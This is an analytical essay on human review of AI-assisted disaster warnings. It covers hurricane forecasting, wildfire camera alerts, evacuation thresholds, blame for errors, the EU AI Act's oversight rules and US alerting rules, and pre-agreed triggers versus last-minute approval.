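DeepMind's model predicted most storm tracks better than the official forecasts did, with an error 18 per cent smaller three days ahead in the Atlantic. The official forecasts were better on wind speed in the eastern Pacific and about as good as the model in the Atlantic. The samples are small, with only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts at five days, many of them for the same storms. The comparison also leaves out the season's first storms, which came before DeepMind's model was available.

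The forecasters used computer models, including DeepMind's once they had it, so these figures don't measure unaided human skill. On most tracks, they would have done better by copying DeepMind's forecast. That fits the wider finding that when an AI is better than people at a task, people using it often do worse than the AI alone. But the model was new in 2025, and the forecasters couldn't know how well it would do. It would have been reckless to ignore the long record of other models because of the new one's results in a few storms.

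Forecasters had an advantage over models in predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues scored these forecasts by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher and detected more cases than the models they were compared with. Those models probably didn't include DeepMind's, which arrived only in 2025.

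DeepMind's lead over the official forecast in predicting hurricane tracks seems to have widened in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives unofficial figures to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. DeepMind's track errors at five days were up to 30 per cent smaller, while the two were about level on wind speed.

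Evacuation planners need forecasts that are consistent as well as accurate. If the predicted landfall jumps back and forth every six hours, a county may order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. Forecasters deliberately give up a little accuracy to avoid this. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its early forecasts jumped around, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

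This advantage may not hold for every storm. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that Michael Brennan, the centre's director, said the AI models had been more consistent from run to run than others for Hurricane Isaias. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Dan Brown, his head of operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs. Both may be right, because Brennan was explaining why his staff had preferred AI to physics-based models for one storm, while Brown was describing models in general.

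For Isaias, the forecasters kept their prediction close to DeepMind's from the start. Physics-based models initially predicted that the storm would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. It came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 hurricane, much as DeepMind's model had predicted, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The forecasters contributed by choosing the right model, and they had prepared for that choice. The National Weather Service says the centre tested AI tools with its partners before using them for operational decisions. The centre had also worked with Google to train the model on its own records of past storms.

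They also knew which models to doubt. The European centre's AI model had predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025, but its wind speed forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. A county official who saw only its output might have prepared for a much weaker hurricane.

Expertise and time explain most of the forecasters' success. They had days to compare several models for each storm, and months between seasons to check how each model had performed. Brown also says that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's structure. That would give forecasters separate information, but perhaps less than he implies, because DeepMind's model also receives current weather data.

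### Checking wildfire cameras

In California, the university-run network ALERTCalifornia monitors for wildfires with more than 1,000 cameras. AI scans the images for smoke and alerts staff at the state fire agency, Cal Fire, who look at the picture and decide whether to send a crew. Reuters reported that in the summer of 2023, the system detected a fire at 3 am in a remote forest east of San Diego. A fire captain called in about 60 firefighters, who put it out within 45 minutes. Time magazine reported that in its first two months the system correctly identified 77 fires before anyone had phoned the emergency line.

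Those figures show that the AI is useful, but to measure what the human check adds, we need to know how many false alarms it removes. *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning on Remote Camera Images* (Govil et al., 2020) reported that an earlier prototype raised fewer than one false alarm per camera per day. Even that rate could mean nearly 1,000 false alarms a day across a network of this size, or about two an hour for each of Cal Fire's 21 command centres. Staff could easily check that many, but fire crews could not respond to them all.

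People are unusually well suited to checking camera alerts for smoke. A dispatcher can usually tell smoke from fog or dust, and can turn the camera, look from a second one, or find out whether a farmer has permission to burn. Looking takes perhaps half a minute, a delay that matters in a high wind but much less than it would in an earthquake.

This is veto-only review, but people who call the emergency line can report some of the fires the AI misses. Mistakes are also fairly easy to correct at this stage. If the picture is unclear, the dispatcher can send one engine to look and leave the camera running, whereas an official deciding on an evacuation has no comparable small first step. Cal Fire doesn't seem to have published how often its staff dismiss a real fire, and the check can't be judged properly without that figure.

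### GANNET in Myanmar and the Palestinian territories

Aid agencies have a different problem, because their AI often summarises documents instead of analysing sensor data. GANNET SituationHub, run by the non-profit Data Friendly Space, collects reports about a crisis and uses a language model to summarise them. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, gives the organisation's own account of its mistakes.

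After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the system took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis reporting. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, an outside body, noticed it during a manual review, and staff at Data Friendly Space removed it from the analysis. In another error, the system cited a UNICEF appeal for information it had taken from a similar document about Cameroon.

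In the Palestinian territories, the system repeatedly combined Gaza and the West Bank as though conditions were the same in both. This hid the severity of the emergency in Gaza and misdescribed what people in the West Bank needed. Analysts corrected errors by hand before publication, and the technical team reconfigured the system to report separately on each governorate, a smaller administrative area. The reconfiguration was more useful than editing each report because it dealt with the cause.

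The propaganda case is good evidence for the value of separate information. People choose GANNET's sources, which was supposed to provide a human check at the start, but the propaganda got past it. People from another organisation, who knew Myanmar's media, spotted the problem. Data Friendly Space's staff also had time to act and were free to overrule the system. Its managers treated corrections as a way to learn about the software, and Mahanta and Johnson argue that organisations that discourage disagreement will get worse oversight.

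But they are reporting on their own work and give no error rates, so we don't know how many mistakes the analysts missed or how many correct statements they changed. Situation reports also allow hours for checking, which flash flood warnings don't.

### What Petrov's decision can prove

The most famous example of a person rejecting a machine's warning occurred on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missiles.

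Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He later said he had not been certain, and that his colleagues, all career soldiers, might have followed procedure. His review worked because he had expertise, some separate information and enough independence to disagree.

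One success proves that a person can catch such an error, but it is weak evidence of how often people will. A reviewer who caught only 5 per cent of false alarms would still have a 1 in 20 chance of catching the first. An agency would need to see about 29 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a reviewer catches at least nine in ten. We also remember Petrov because he was right, and an equally sceptical officer might have dismissed a real attack.

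Petrov's example also applies poorly to disaster warnings, because rejecting the alarm was the cautious choice for him but is often the riskier choice for a flood official.

### Does the gain survive as models improve?

As AI forecasts become more accurate, we might expect human forecasters to stop being useful once they fall behind. That isn't quite right. A less accurate forecast can still improve a more accurate one if it tends to be wrong at different times. Suppose both forecasts are right on average, and we can choose how much weight to give each. Adding the person's forecast to the AI's reduces the typical error when

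r < E(AI) / E(person)

where E is the typical size of each one's errors and r is the correlation between them.

For three-day Atlantic track forecasts in 2025, DeepMind's average error was 66.5 and the official forecast's was 81.4, a ratio of 0.82. Combining the two forecasts could improve on DeepMind's alone if the correlation between their errors was below 0.82. If the AI's errors fell to half the size of the forecasters', the correlation would have to be below 0.5. These figures are rough because they treat average errors as a measure of spread and ignore the direction of track errors. The verification report gives the size of the errors but not their correlation, which would be easy to calculate from the same records.

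When forecasters match their forecast to DeepMind's, as they did for Isaias, their errors become more correlated with the model's. Their forecast will usually be more accurate, but it will be wrong on the same storms, so it stops being a check on the model. This is probably a good trade for a weather service most of the time, but the public shouldn't treat agreement between the official forecast and the AI as confirmation from two independent sources.

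Better models will also make it harder for reviewers to know when to disagree with them. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that forecasters like to know why they are getting the right answer, and that with DeepMind's model he doesn't know why. A reviewer who can't tell how the AI reaches its forecasts has little basis for challenging one she suspects is wrong.

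Human reviewers should stay useful longest as a source of information the model doesn't have. However good a flood model becomes, it can't use a phone call from the bridge unless somebody enters what the caller reported. But agencies will probably find ways to feed such information into models, with more cameras, cheap sensors and software that monitors emergency calls. A deputy watching the creek, who may be hard to replace this year, may therefore be much easier to replace in five years.

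### Forecasting the hazard and deciding whom to warn

Even a perfect forecast would not determine who should evacuate. In *To Evacuate or Shelter in Place*, Dosa and colleagues (2012) studied nursing-home residents exposed to four hurricanes on the US Gulf Coast and estimated that evacuation itself raised a resident's chance of dying within 90 days by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points.

Suppose evacuating a nursing home raises its residents' death rate by 3 percentage points, and a flood that reached the home would kill 30 per cent of those who stayed. Moving them saves lives only if the chance of that flood is above 10 per cent. A healthy family next door loses little more than a night's sleep by leaving, so it might sensibly go at 1 per cent. If the forecast is 5 per cent, the family should leave and the nursing home should probably move its residents upstairs. A better model might change the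 forecast, but someone still has to weigh the harm of evacuating against the harm of the flood.

Software could apply a different threshold to each building if officials chose the thresholds in advance. It would be worse at handling news that arrives during the storm, such as a failed generator or stuck buses at a care home. A manager who knows the home can act on that news immediately. Responsibility may also be a reason to leave such a choice to an official, whether or not the official would choose better than the software.

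It is much less clear that people are good at deciding when to warn the public. In the testbed trials, forecasters could label each threatened area as a full warning or a milder advisory. Some chose a warning about half the time and others about 95 per cent of the time. They were working on different storms, but the range suggests that whether a family gets a warning may depend on where it lives or who is on shift. In Valencia, the long delay in alerting the public came despite a red weather warning.

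The hurricane centre can show that its forecasters are skilled because it has scored their predictions for decades. Nobody seems to keep a similar record of evacuation decisions. A county could start one by recording, for each decision to warn or hold back, the forecast probability at the time, whom it told to leave, any information the reviewer added, and what flooding followed.

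## Responsibility, public trust and the law

A record of past decisions would show whether a county's reviewers make its warnings more accurate, but it would not settle whether a person should approve warnings. Some people believe an official must answer for a warning even if her approval does nothing for its accuracy. If a county's AI and its reviewer made exactly the same mistakes for ten years, accuracy would no longer be a reason for review, but these people would have as much reason as before to require it.

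### Why a person might have to answer

The law gives particular officials the power to order an evacuation. In Texas, for example, an elected county judge or mayor may do so. Software holds no office, and SAPEA questions whether AI has a mandate to make such serious decisions, or even to support them.

Democratic authority matters because a warning decision involves values as well as forecasts. A county that warns at a 1 per cent chance of flooding will disrupt many more lives than one that warns at 5 per cent, and a flood model can't determine how much disruption residents should accept. SAPEA argues that such values are hard to formalise, and that AI can't take part in the democratic debate people use to settle conflicts between values. If an elected official sets the threshold, residents who disagree with it can vote her out.

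People who lost a relative or a home also deserve an explanation. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that work on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the AI and neglects whether the people affected can understand, question and change the decision. Ji mainly discusses life choices such as careers, but a resident of the county's northern district might equally want to know why no alert came. If the reviewer who approved the decision can reply only that the model ranked the district low, she has given the resident little explanation.

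These arguments show that somebody must hold the authority, choose the values and explain the result, but not that somebody must approve each warning. Requiring approval can also lead to deaths. In the county example, the veto-only reviewer raised missed floods from 2 to 3.8 per 1,000 situations. Anyone who defended that veto on grounds of responsibility alone would have to think it worth the additional missed floods.

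### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that a person working within an automated system may take the blame for failures they could barely control. She compared this role to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

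One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Many accounts blamed the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over without reliable airspeed readings.

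A warning reviewer could be in a similar position if proposed warnings arrive faster than she can read them. Some would wait too long however hard she worked, but she would be the person on duty if one of the delayed warnings was for a real flood.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues, gives some experimental support to Elish's worry. Participants assigned blame for hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. They put more blame on whichever had made the only error, but when both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. A reviewer who approves an AI's mistake has also made one, so the public may blame her more than the system.

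A false warning can bring blame on an agency and its leaders as well as the operator who sent it. After Hawaii's false missile alert, the state fired the employee who sent it, and the head of its emergency management agency resigned. Federal investigators criticised the agency for having no procedure to stop one person from sending such an alert by mistake. No AI was involved, so the case doesn't show how people would divide the blame between a reviewer and a model.

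The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight also suggest a fair way to assign blame. A reviewer can reasonably be blamed for an error if she had the power to stop it, enough knowledge to see it and time to act. If she lacked any of these, more of the blame belongs to whoever designed her job. Misplaced blame also does practical harm, because officials who fear it tend to delay. Green objects to oversight mandates partly because they make it easy to blame junior staff.

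### When the agency answers for its rules

An agency can take responsibility for its warnings without approving each one. A county's elected board could choose the threshold at a public meeting, publish its reasons, name the officer who maintains the system, and answer for every warning that follows. SAPEA supports part of this approach. It wants officials to set thresholds and priorities before a crisis, whether the estimate will come from an AI system or an expert, so that they can justify a decision even when it turns out badly.

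The earthquake of April 2009 in L'Aquila, Italy, killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter over reassuring statements made before it. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence. SAPEA uses the case as an example of the legal danger of confusing an uncertain forecast with the rule for acting on it. If the authorities had agreed beforehand who would estimate the risk and who would decide what to tell the public, the courts would have had a clearer basis for judging each person's part.

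Earthquake agencies already take responsibility for warnings that no person approved. After the false alert for Carson City and Japan's magnitude 9.9 warning, the USGS and the Japan Meteorological Agency each investigated, published the cause and began correcting the software. In Valencia, where an official did have to approve the alert, a judge is still trying to establish who was responsible nearly two years later. The comparison is a little unfair, because it is much easier to be open about a false alarm than about 233 deaths. Still, it suggests that requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee it will be clear who was at fault.

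Responsibility can also become unclear when several offices share a task, as three did in the Altadena evacuations. A rule that makes "the county" responsible therefore needs to name an office within it.

An agency can be answerable for a warning without having to pay compensation for its mistakes. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the families of fishermen lost in a storm off Massachusetts sued over the National Weather Service's failure to repair a weather buoy. They won at trial, but the appeals court reversed because American law protects the federal government from claims about its policy choices. Families in a similar position might receive an apology or see an official resign, but get no compensation.

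### Do people trust an alert more when a person sends it?

A reviewer who did not make warnings more accurate could still save lives if her approval made people more willing to act on them. Suppose 60 per cent of residents would respond to an automatic warning and 70 per cent to one that a reviewer had approved. Even if she blocked one real warning in ten, the overall response would still rise from 60 to 63 per cent. Review would stop being worthwhile if she blocked more than about one in seven, and any delay would lower that limit.

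People may prefer official warnings. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from AI. When the two agreed, participants' trust and their intention to protect themselves both rose. When the two conflicted, participants thought about how much they might regret a wrong choice and tended to follow the more severe warning.

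That last result limits what a veto can achieve. If an app warns of a severe flood and the county issues only a mild notice, many residents may follow the app. The result on agreement has both a benefit and a risk, because people may gain confidence even when the official forecast merely copies the AI's.

These experiments measured intentions, and trust in government varies widely between countries. They also compared a government source with an AI source, rather than AI warnings with and without human approval. An earthquake alert can carry an agency's name without any review, so an agency might gain most of the extra trust by putting its name on an automatic warning.

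Researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University designed an experiment to test how people react to a wrong alert. It assigns 420 people from a disaster-prone community to one of four versions of a social media post about an approaching hurricane. The post comes from either an AI system or a person, and it gives either correct instructions or a shelter address and route that local people should recognise as wrong. Participants rate the message's credibility, trustworthiness and helpfulness, describe their emotions, and report how likely they are to follow the alert, share it or help others.

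The researchers expected their experiment to show that people find an AI's alerts less credible than a person's and lose more trust after an AI's mistakes. Their July 2025 conference abstract contains no results, so the experiment can't yet count as evidence.

Completed research on other government services supports the second prediction. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung found that people were more likely to expect errors from other AI systems after learning of one AI system's error, for example in allocating disability benefits, than to expect errors from other officials after learning of one official's error. One county's faulty AI alert could therefore make residents of the next county doubt their own county's AI alerts. A reviewer would protect other agencies' reputations as well as her own agency's if she prevented such errors, but not if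 she merely signed off on them.

### Which warning systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act sets its main rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises police, fire or medical services, or triages emergency patients. The Copenhagen system that listened for cardiac arrests is this kind of tool. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* reports that AI is spreading quickly in emergency call centres.

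Public warnings are harder to classify, and SAPEA is inconsistent about them. Its summary of the law puts general early-warning tools outside Annex III unless they directly affect the dispatch of emergency services or involve public benefits. But in an example about the 2021 German floods, SAPEA assumes that a supplier of AI for early warning and damage assessment would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The summary fits point 5(d) better, because that point doesn't mention public alerts.

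The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a system's classification depends largely on what its supplier intends it to do. The table shows how the rules would probably apply.

| System | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks emergency calls for dispatch | High-risk under point 5(d) |
| Flood model that proposes public alerts | Outside point 5(d) |
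| AI that detects danger at a water-supply dam | Possibly high-risk, as a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Earthquake program that applies only fixed rules written by people | Possibly not an AI system at all |
| General chatbot that an official uses to draft an alert | Not high-risk for that reason alone |

Oddly, a tool that decides whether 50,000 people receive a flood alert may not have to meet the strict oversight rules that apply to one that decides which of two ambulances leaves first. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on point 5(d), but guidelines can't add a category that the law leaves out.

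Even a listed system can escape the high-risk rules if its supplier judges that it poses no significant risk. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this exemption because no authority checks the supplier's judgement before the system goes on sale. A system can qualify, for example, if it won't replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review, so a supplier can avoid the rules meant to make human review effective by promising that review will take place.

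Human review can also help exempt AI-drafted alerts from a legal disclosure requirement. Article 50 requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The exception does not require the reviewer to be good at finding mistakes. Because an organisation can hold editorial responsibility, the law already allows an agency to answer for a message on this point.

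None of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply yet, because the EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the change, attributes it to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Some older systems get a further grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

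The same law weakened a rule that applies to all kinds of AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. For a flood-warning system outside the high-risk list, this is almost all the Act requires on the reviewer's competence.

### Does Article 14 forbid automatic warnings?

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text of that article of the Act with the July 2026 amendments, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. SAPEA states that the article explicitly prohibits human-out-of-the-loop systems for high-risk uses, and so rules out fully autonomous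 decisions even when time is short, but the Commission's text contains no such explicit prohibition.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it in only one case. When certain systems identify a person from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match, with exceptions for policing and border control. This rule would be largely unnecessary if the article already required human approval of every high-risk decision. The article also asks for oversight in proportion to a system's "level of autonomy", which suggests that the law allows some autonomy.

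SAPEA is still partly right. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system and notice malfunctions, which would be hard to reconcile with leaving it unattended. The most natural reading is that the article permits a human on the loop but probably not an unwatched system. A dispatch system could therefore send ambulances automatically while a trained supervisor watched and could intervene.

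EU data protection law has a separate rule on decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court considered how strongly the automated score influenced the final decision, even though a person at the bank formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making an automated decision under data protection law. The rule covers decisions about individuals that use their personal data, so it might apply to software that ranks callers but probably not to a siren that warns a whole valley.

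### Why the Act names only automation bias

Article 14 requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names no others, but reviewers may also distrust a good system after one error, look for evidence that fits their first guess, or wait too long for certainty.

Nobody has given an official reason for the choice. The phrase was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament had warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and that a human in the loop can't always correct the machine. The final Act leaves out this explanation.

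Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the choice reflects a preference for human autonomy, in which wrongly rejecting an AI's advice seems less serious than wrongly following it. That preference is reasonable where rejection is the safe option, as with a doubtful facial recognition match, but rejecting a flood warning is usually riskier than accepting it. A supplier that followed the Act's emphasis too closely could encourage reviewers to block good warnings.

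Awareness is also a weak remedy. Kunar and Watson's mild caution about the mammography tool had no effect on how people used it, and a supplier might treat a similar sentence in the manual as enough. The Act places the explicit duty on suppliers, who control the screen and the instructions, but employers control workload, shifts and staffing, which also affect automation bias. Employers must still assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include awareness of automation bias.

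Enforcing the duty would be difficult because a single mistake rarely proves bias. Suppose one reviewer in ten approves everything, while the others wrongly approve 20 per cent of false flags. If a court knows only that a reviewer approved one false flag, the chance that she approves everything is 36 per cent. If she approved three false flags in a row, the chance is 93 per cent, but few counties will have such a clear record. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the reviewer's working conditions and how quickly she made each decision.

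### American rules on AI and public alerts

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set out the main federal rules on the government's own use of AI in an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of dams and emergency services is high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight, though they can grant waivers from these requirements.

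The memorandum covers federal bodies such as the National Weather Service and the USGS, but not county emergency offices. It is also unclear how it applies to forecasting. A forecaster who compares five models could argue that none of them is a principal basis for her warning, though this would be harder to defend if she nearly always followed one.

Separate rules control who may send alerts. FEMA runs the national system that carries official warnings to phones, radio and television. To use it, a state or local authority needs compatible software, a signed agreement with FEMA, state approval of the kinds of alert it may send, and trained staff. These rules don't require a person to approve each warning. For example, ShakeAlert's earthquake warnings reach phones through the same system automatically.

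The Federal Communications Commission allows an imminent-threat alert to phones only if the event is already happening or is "likely", meaning a probability above 50 per cent. Under the cost-loss rule, a county may need to warn at 5 per cent. The Commission's limit can't be very strict in practice, because most tornado warnings are false alarms and they still reach phones. But a cautious official who read the limit literally could cite it as a reason to wait, and an AI system built to follow it literally would always wait until the probability passed 50 per cent.

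### Does any rule require proof that review works?

Neither the AI Act nor the American rules set a minimum share of errors a reviewer must catch, or require an agency to show that the AI and the reviewer together do better than the AI alone. The AI Act comes closest, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "effective" would be meaningless if nobody checked whether the measures worked. They suggest the best standard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to accept the cost.

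The federal memorandum requires testing that reflects real conditions. An agency could include its reviewers in the test, but it doesn't have to compare their decisions with the AI's. FEMA requires local authorities to show every month that they can send a message through its system. This doesn't show whether their officials would recognise a flood that the AI had missed.

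## Alternatives to approval at the last minute

The law leaves most warning agencies free to choose when people check warnings. Officials can approve each message just before it goes out, make the decision months earlier, object within a few minutes, or send a milder message while they find out more.

### Triggers agreed before the event

A pre-agreed trigger is a threshold, set before an event, that starts a warning or other action when a reading or forecast crosses it. For example, a county board might decide in spring that if the river gauge at the mill bridge passes three metres, every phone on the flood plain will get an evacuation message the board has already approved. On the night of a flood, the duty officer then only has to check whether the river has passed three metres, because the board has already decided that this justifies waking 4,000 people.

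Aid agencies use triggers on a large scale to release money before a forecast disaster, a practice they call anticipatory action. They activated anticipatory action plans 146 times in 54 countries in 2025, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). Anticipation Hub counted 47 activations in 2022. The 2025 plans released almost $120 million. The 9.6 million people counted in *Anticipatory Action in 2025* include some who received only an early warning.

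The biggest funder is the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). According to CERF (2025), the UN's senior official in a country requests a plan, and agencies then agree on a trigger, a list of actions, funding and a way to learn from the result. The head of the UN's humanitarian work endorses the plan, usually for two years at first. The plan covers shocks that occur about once every three to five years. When a forecast meets the trigger, an automated process allocates the money to projects that CERF has already approved. A World Food Programme interviewee in allAfrica's *COP30* called the planning "the longest and most detailed part".

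Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, shows what this preparation can achieve. Cuba's plan took effect within four minutes of the forecast reaching the threshold on 24 October, and released $4 million five days before landfall. Haiti's plan had released the same amount on 21 October. Jamaica had no such plan with CERF. The UN's analysts flagged the danger on 23 October, but CERF approved $4 million for Jamaica only after the storm had struck on 28 October. CERF says this was still several days faster than usual because of the monitoring for the other two countries.

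Payment figures can't show how often a trigger fired in vain or failed to fire before a disaster. About 20 of CERF's plans were past the development stage in 2025. If each responds to a shock that comes once in three to five years, between four and seven should fire in a typical year, and eight had fired by mid-November. The thresholds are not obviously too strict or too loose, but the count would be the same if half the payments had gone out ahead of storms that turned away. Suppose a country has five severe floods in 20 years and its trigger fires five times, three of them before a severe flood. The trigger fired as often as planned, but it fired in vain twice and missed two floods. An agency can estimate both errors before it adopts a trigger by running the rule on old forecasts.

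A false alarm does less harm when it triggers aid than when it triggers an evacuation, because a poor family can still use the cash if no flood comes. Before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households under a plan funded by the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill, Dercon and Brunckhorst, 2021) found that recipients were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that were not paid. This is good evidence that early cash helps, but it doesn't show that a preset threshold would trigger evacuation orders at the right time.

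An unnecessary payment can still do harm if it uses up the fund. By mid-November 2025, the plans for Cuba, Haiti and the Philippines were officially active but had no pre-arranged CERF money left, so a second storm that crossed the threshold would have released nothing until CERF added more. A county that evacuates has a similar problem if it has too few buses and shelter staff left for the next flood.

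Releasing the money in stages can reduce this risk. Mozambique's cyclone plan was unfinished when Cyclone Chido approached in December 2024. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA’s anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response*, the UN approved $4 million two days before landfall, on condition that the wind was still dangerous when the storm reached the coast. The storm met that condition, and the UN released the money at once. An alerting authority could likewise open shelters at one threshold and order people to leave at a higher one.

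### What a trigger does with a biased record

A trigger moves human judgement to an earlier and calmer stage, but the people who choose the threshold may still rely on a faulty record. In the county's northern district, for example, the log contains only three of the ten dangerous floods in ten years. The board tests a trigger of 60 millimetres of rain in a day. Over those ten years, 12 storms would have set it off, and nine of them caused a dangerous flood. Only three of those nine floods are in the log, so the trigger appears to have given nine false alarms instead of three. The board decides it is too sensitive and raises it to 90 millimetres. The northern district will now get fewer warnings than it needs, even though nobody was tired, rushed or afraid of blame when the board made its decision.

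Poor data can also leave a place with no trigger. When the UN chooses countries for new plans, it considers whether a predictive model is feasible and how much money CERF has. Both criteria are sensible, since a trigger built on bad forecasts would waste scarce funds, but they favour places that already have good records.

The main advantage of a written threshold is that residents can challenge it before anyone is in danger. Someone from the northern district could bring photographs of the missing floods to the board's meeting, but she could hardly argue with a reviewer at 3 am. Luxembourg's rule about rainfall at Findel airport was also written in advance, but it stayed in force until the flood exposed its weakness. Publishing a threshold is therefore only useful if someone checks it against what has happened.

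Two clauses in the rule would prevent some of the worst failures. The first should require the county to warn when readings cross the trigger but still allow a warning below it, so that an official who hears of water on a northern road can act. The second should cover a gauge that stops reporting, because the flood may have carried it away. If a gauge sends no data for ten minutes during heavy rain, the county could send a mild warning and phone someone nearby.

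### Warnings that go out unless someone objects

In the many situations that are too varied for a fixed threshold, an agency can let the AI propose a warning, tell the reviewer when it will go out, and send it at that time unless she stops it. This is a form of human-on-the-loop oversight, and Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank put a version of it at level six of their ten-level scale of automation in 1978. The reviewer has only as much time to stop the warning as the hazard allows.

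The benefit arises when the reviewer does not respond in time. Suppose the reviewer in the county example, who could veto the AI's flags, responds in time to only 60 per cent of them because she is asleep, driving or dealing with another creek, but is as accurate as before when she does respond. The results for 1,000 situations with 20 floods then depend heavily on what happens to the other 40 per cent of flags.

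| Unanswered flags | Correct warnings | Missed warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| Sent | 16.9 | 3.1 | 25.5 |

If the county sends the unanswered flags, it issues about 27 more warnings and misses 7.2 fewer floods. This is worthwhile if missing a flood is more than 3.7 times as bad as issuing a warning, because an unanswered flag still means a 27 per cent chance of a flood. In Kerr County, key officials were asleep or away, and no system was ready to propose instructions to the public. With such a system, a rule like this might have sent instructions to people along the Guadalupe while the dispatcher was still looking for a supervisor.

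Under this arrangement, if a stuck gauge triggers a proposal to evacuate a valley while the reviewer's phone is switched off, people evacuate unnecessarily. False proposals are most numerous during a storm, when the reviewer may also be too busy to stop them. And because warnings go out unless the reviewer objects, one who tends to follow the machine will let more bad proposals through than she would if she had to sign each one.

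An agency can reduce these risks by using the countdown only for messages that do little harm when wrong, and by alerting another official if the reviewer hasn't opened the proposal halfway through the countdown. It should also record whether the reviewer looked at a proposal and agreed, or never saw it. Otherwise both cases will look the same in its files, and nobody will know how much review took place.

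### Hawaii's false alert and two-person approval

Hawaii's false missile alert of 13 January 2018 is the best-known example used to argue for requiring a second person to approve an alert. At 8.05 am a night-shift supervisor tested the incoming day shift with an unannounced drill by playing a recording over the phone. The recording included the word "exercise" three times at the beginning and three times at the end, but it also included the phrase "this is not a drill". The day-shift supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was out of the room. The warning officer at the alerting terminal chose the live message, and the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes", according to a later report by the FCC, the federal communications regulator.

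The officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert later said he believed the attack was real, although early accounts blamed a slip. Scientific American's *Hawaii's Missile Alert Gaffe*, for example, described an employee picking the wrong item from a confusing menu. If he did believe the attack was real, a clearer menu would not have stopped him, and neither could the confirmation prompt, because it left him to check his own belief. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* reports that the state's investigation still listed poor software design among the causes.

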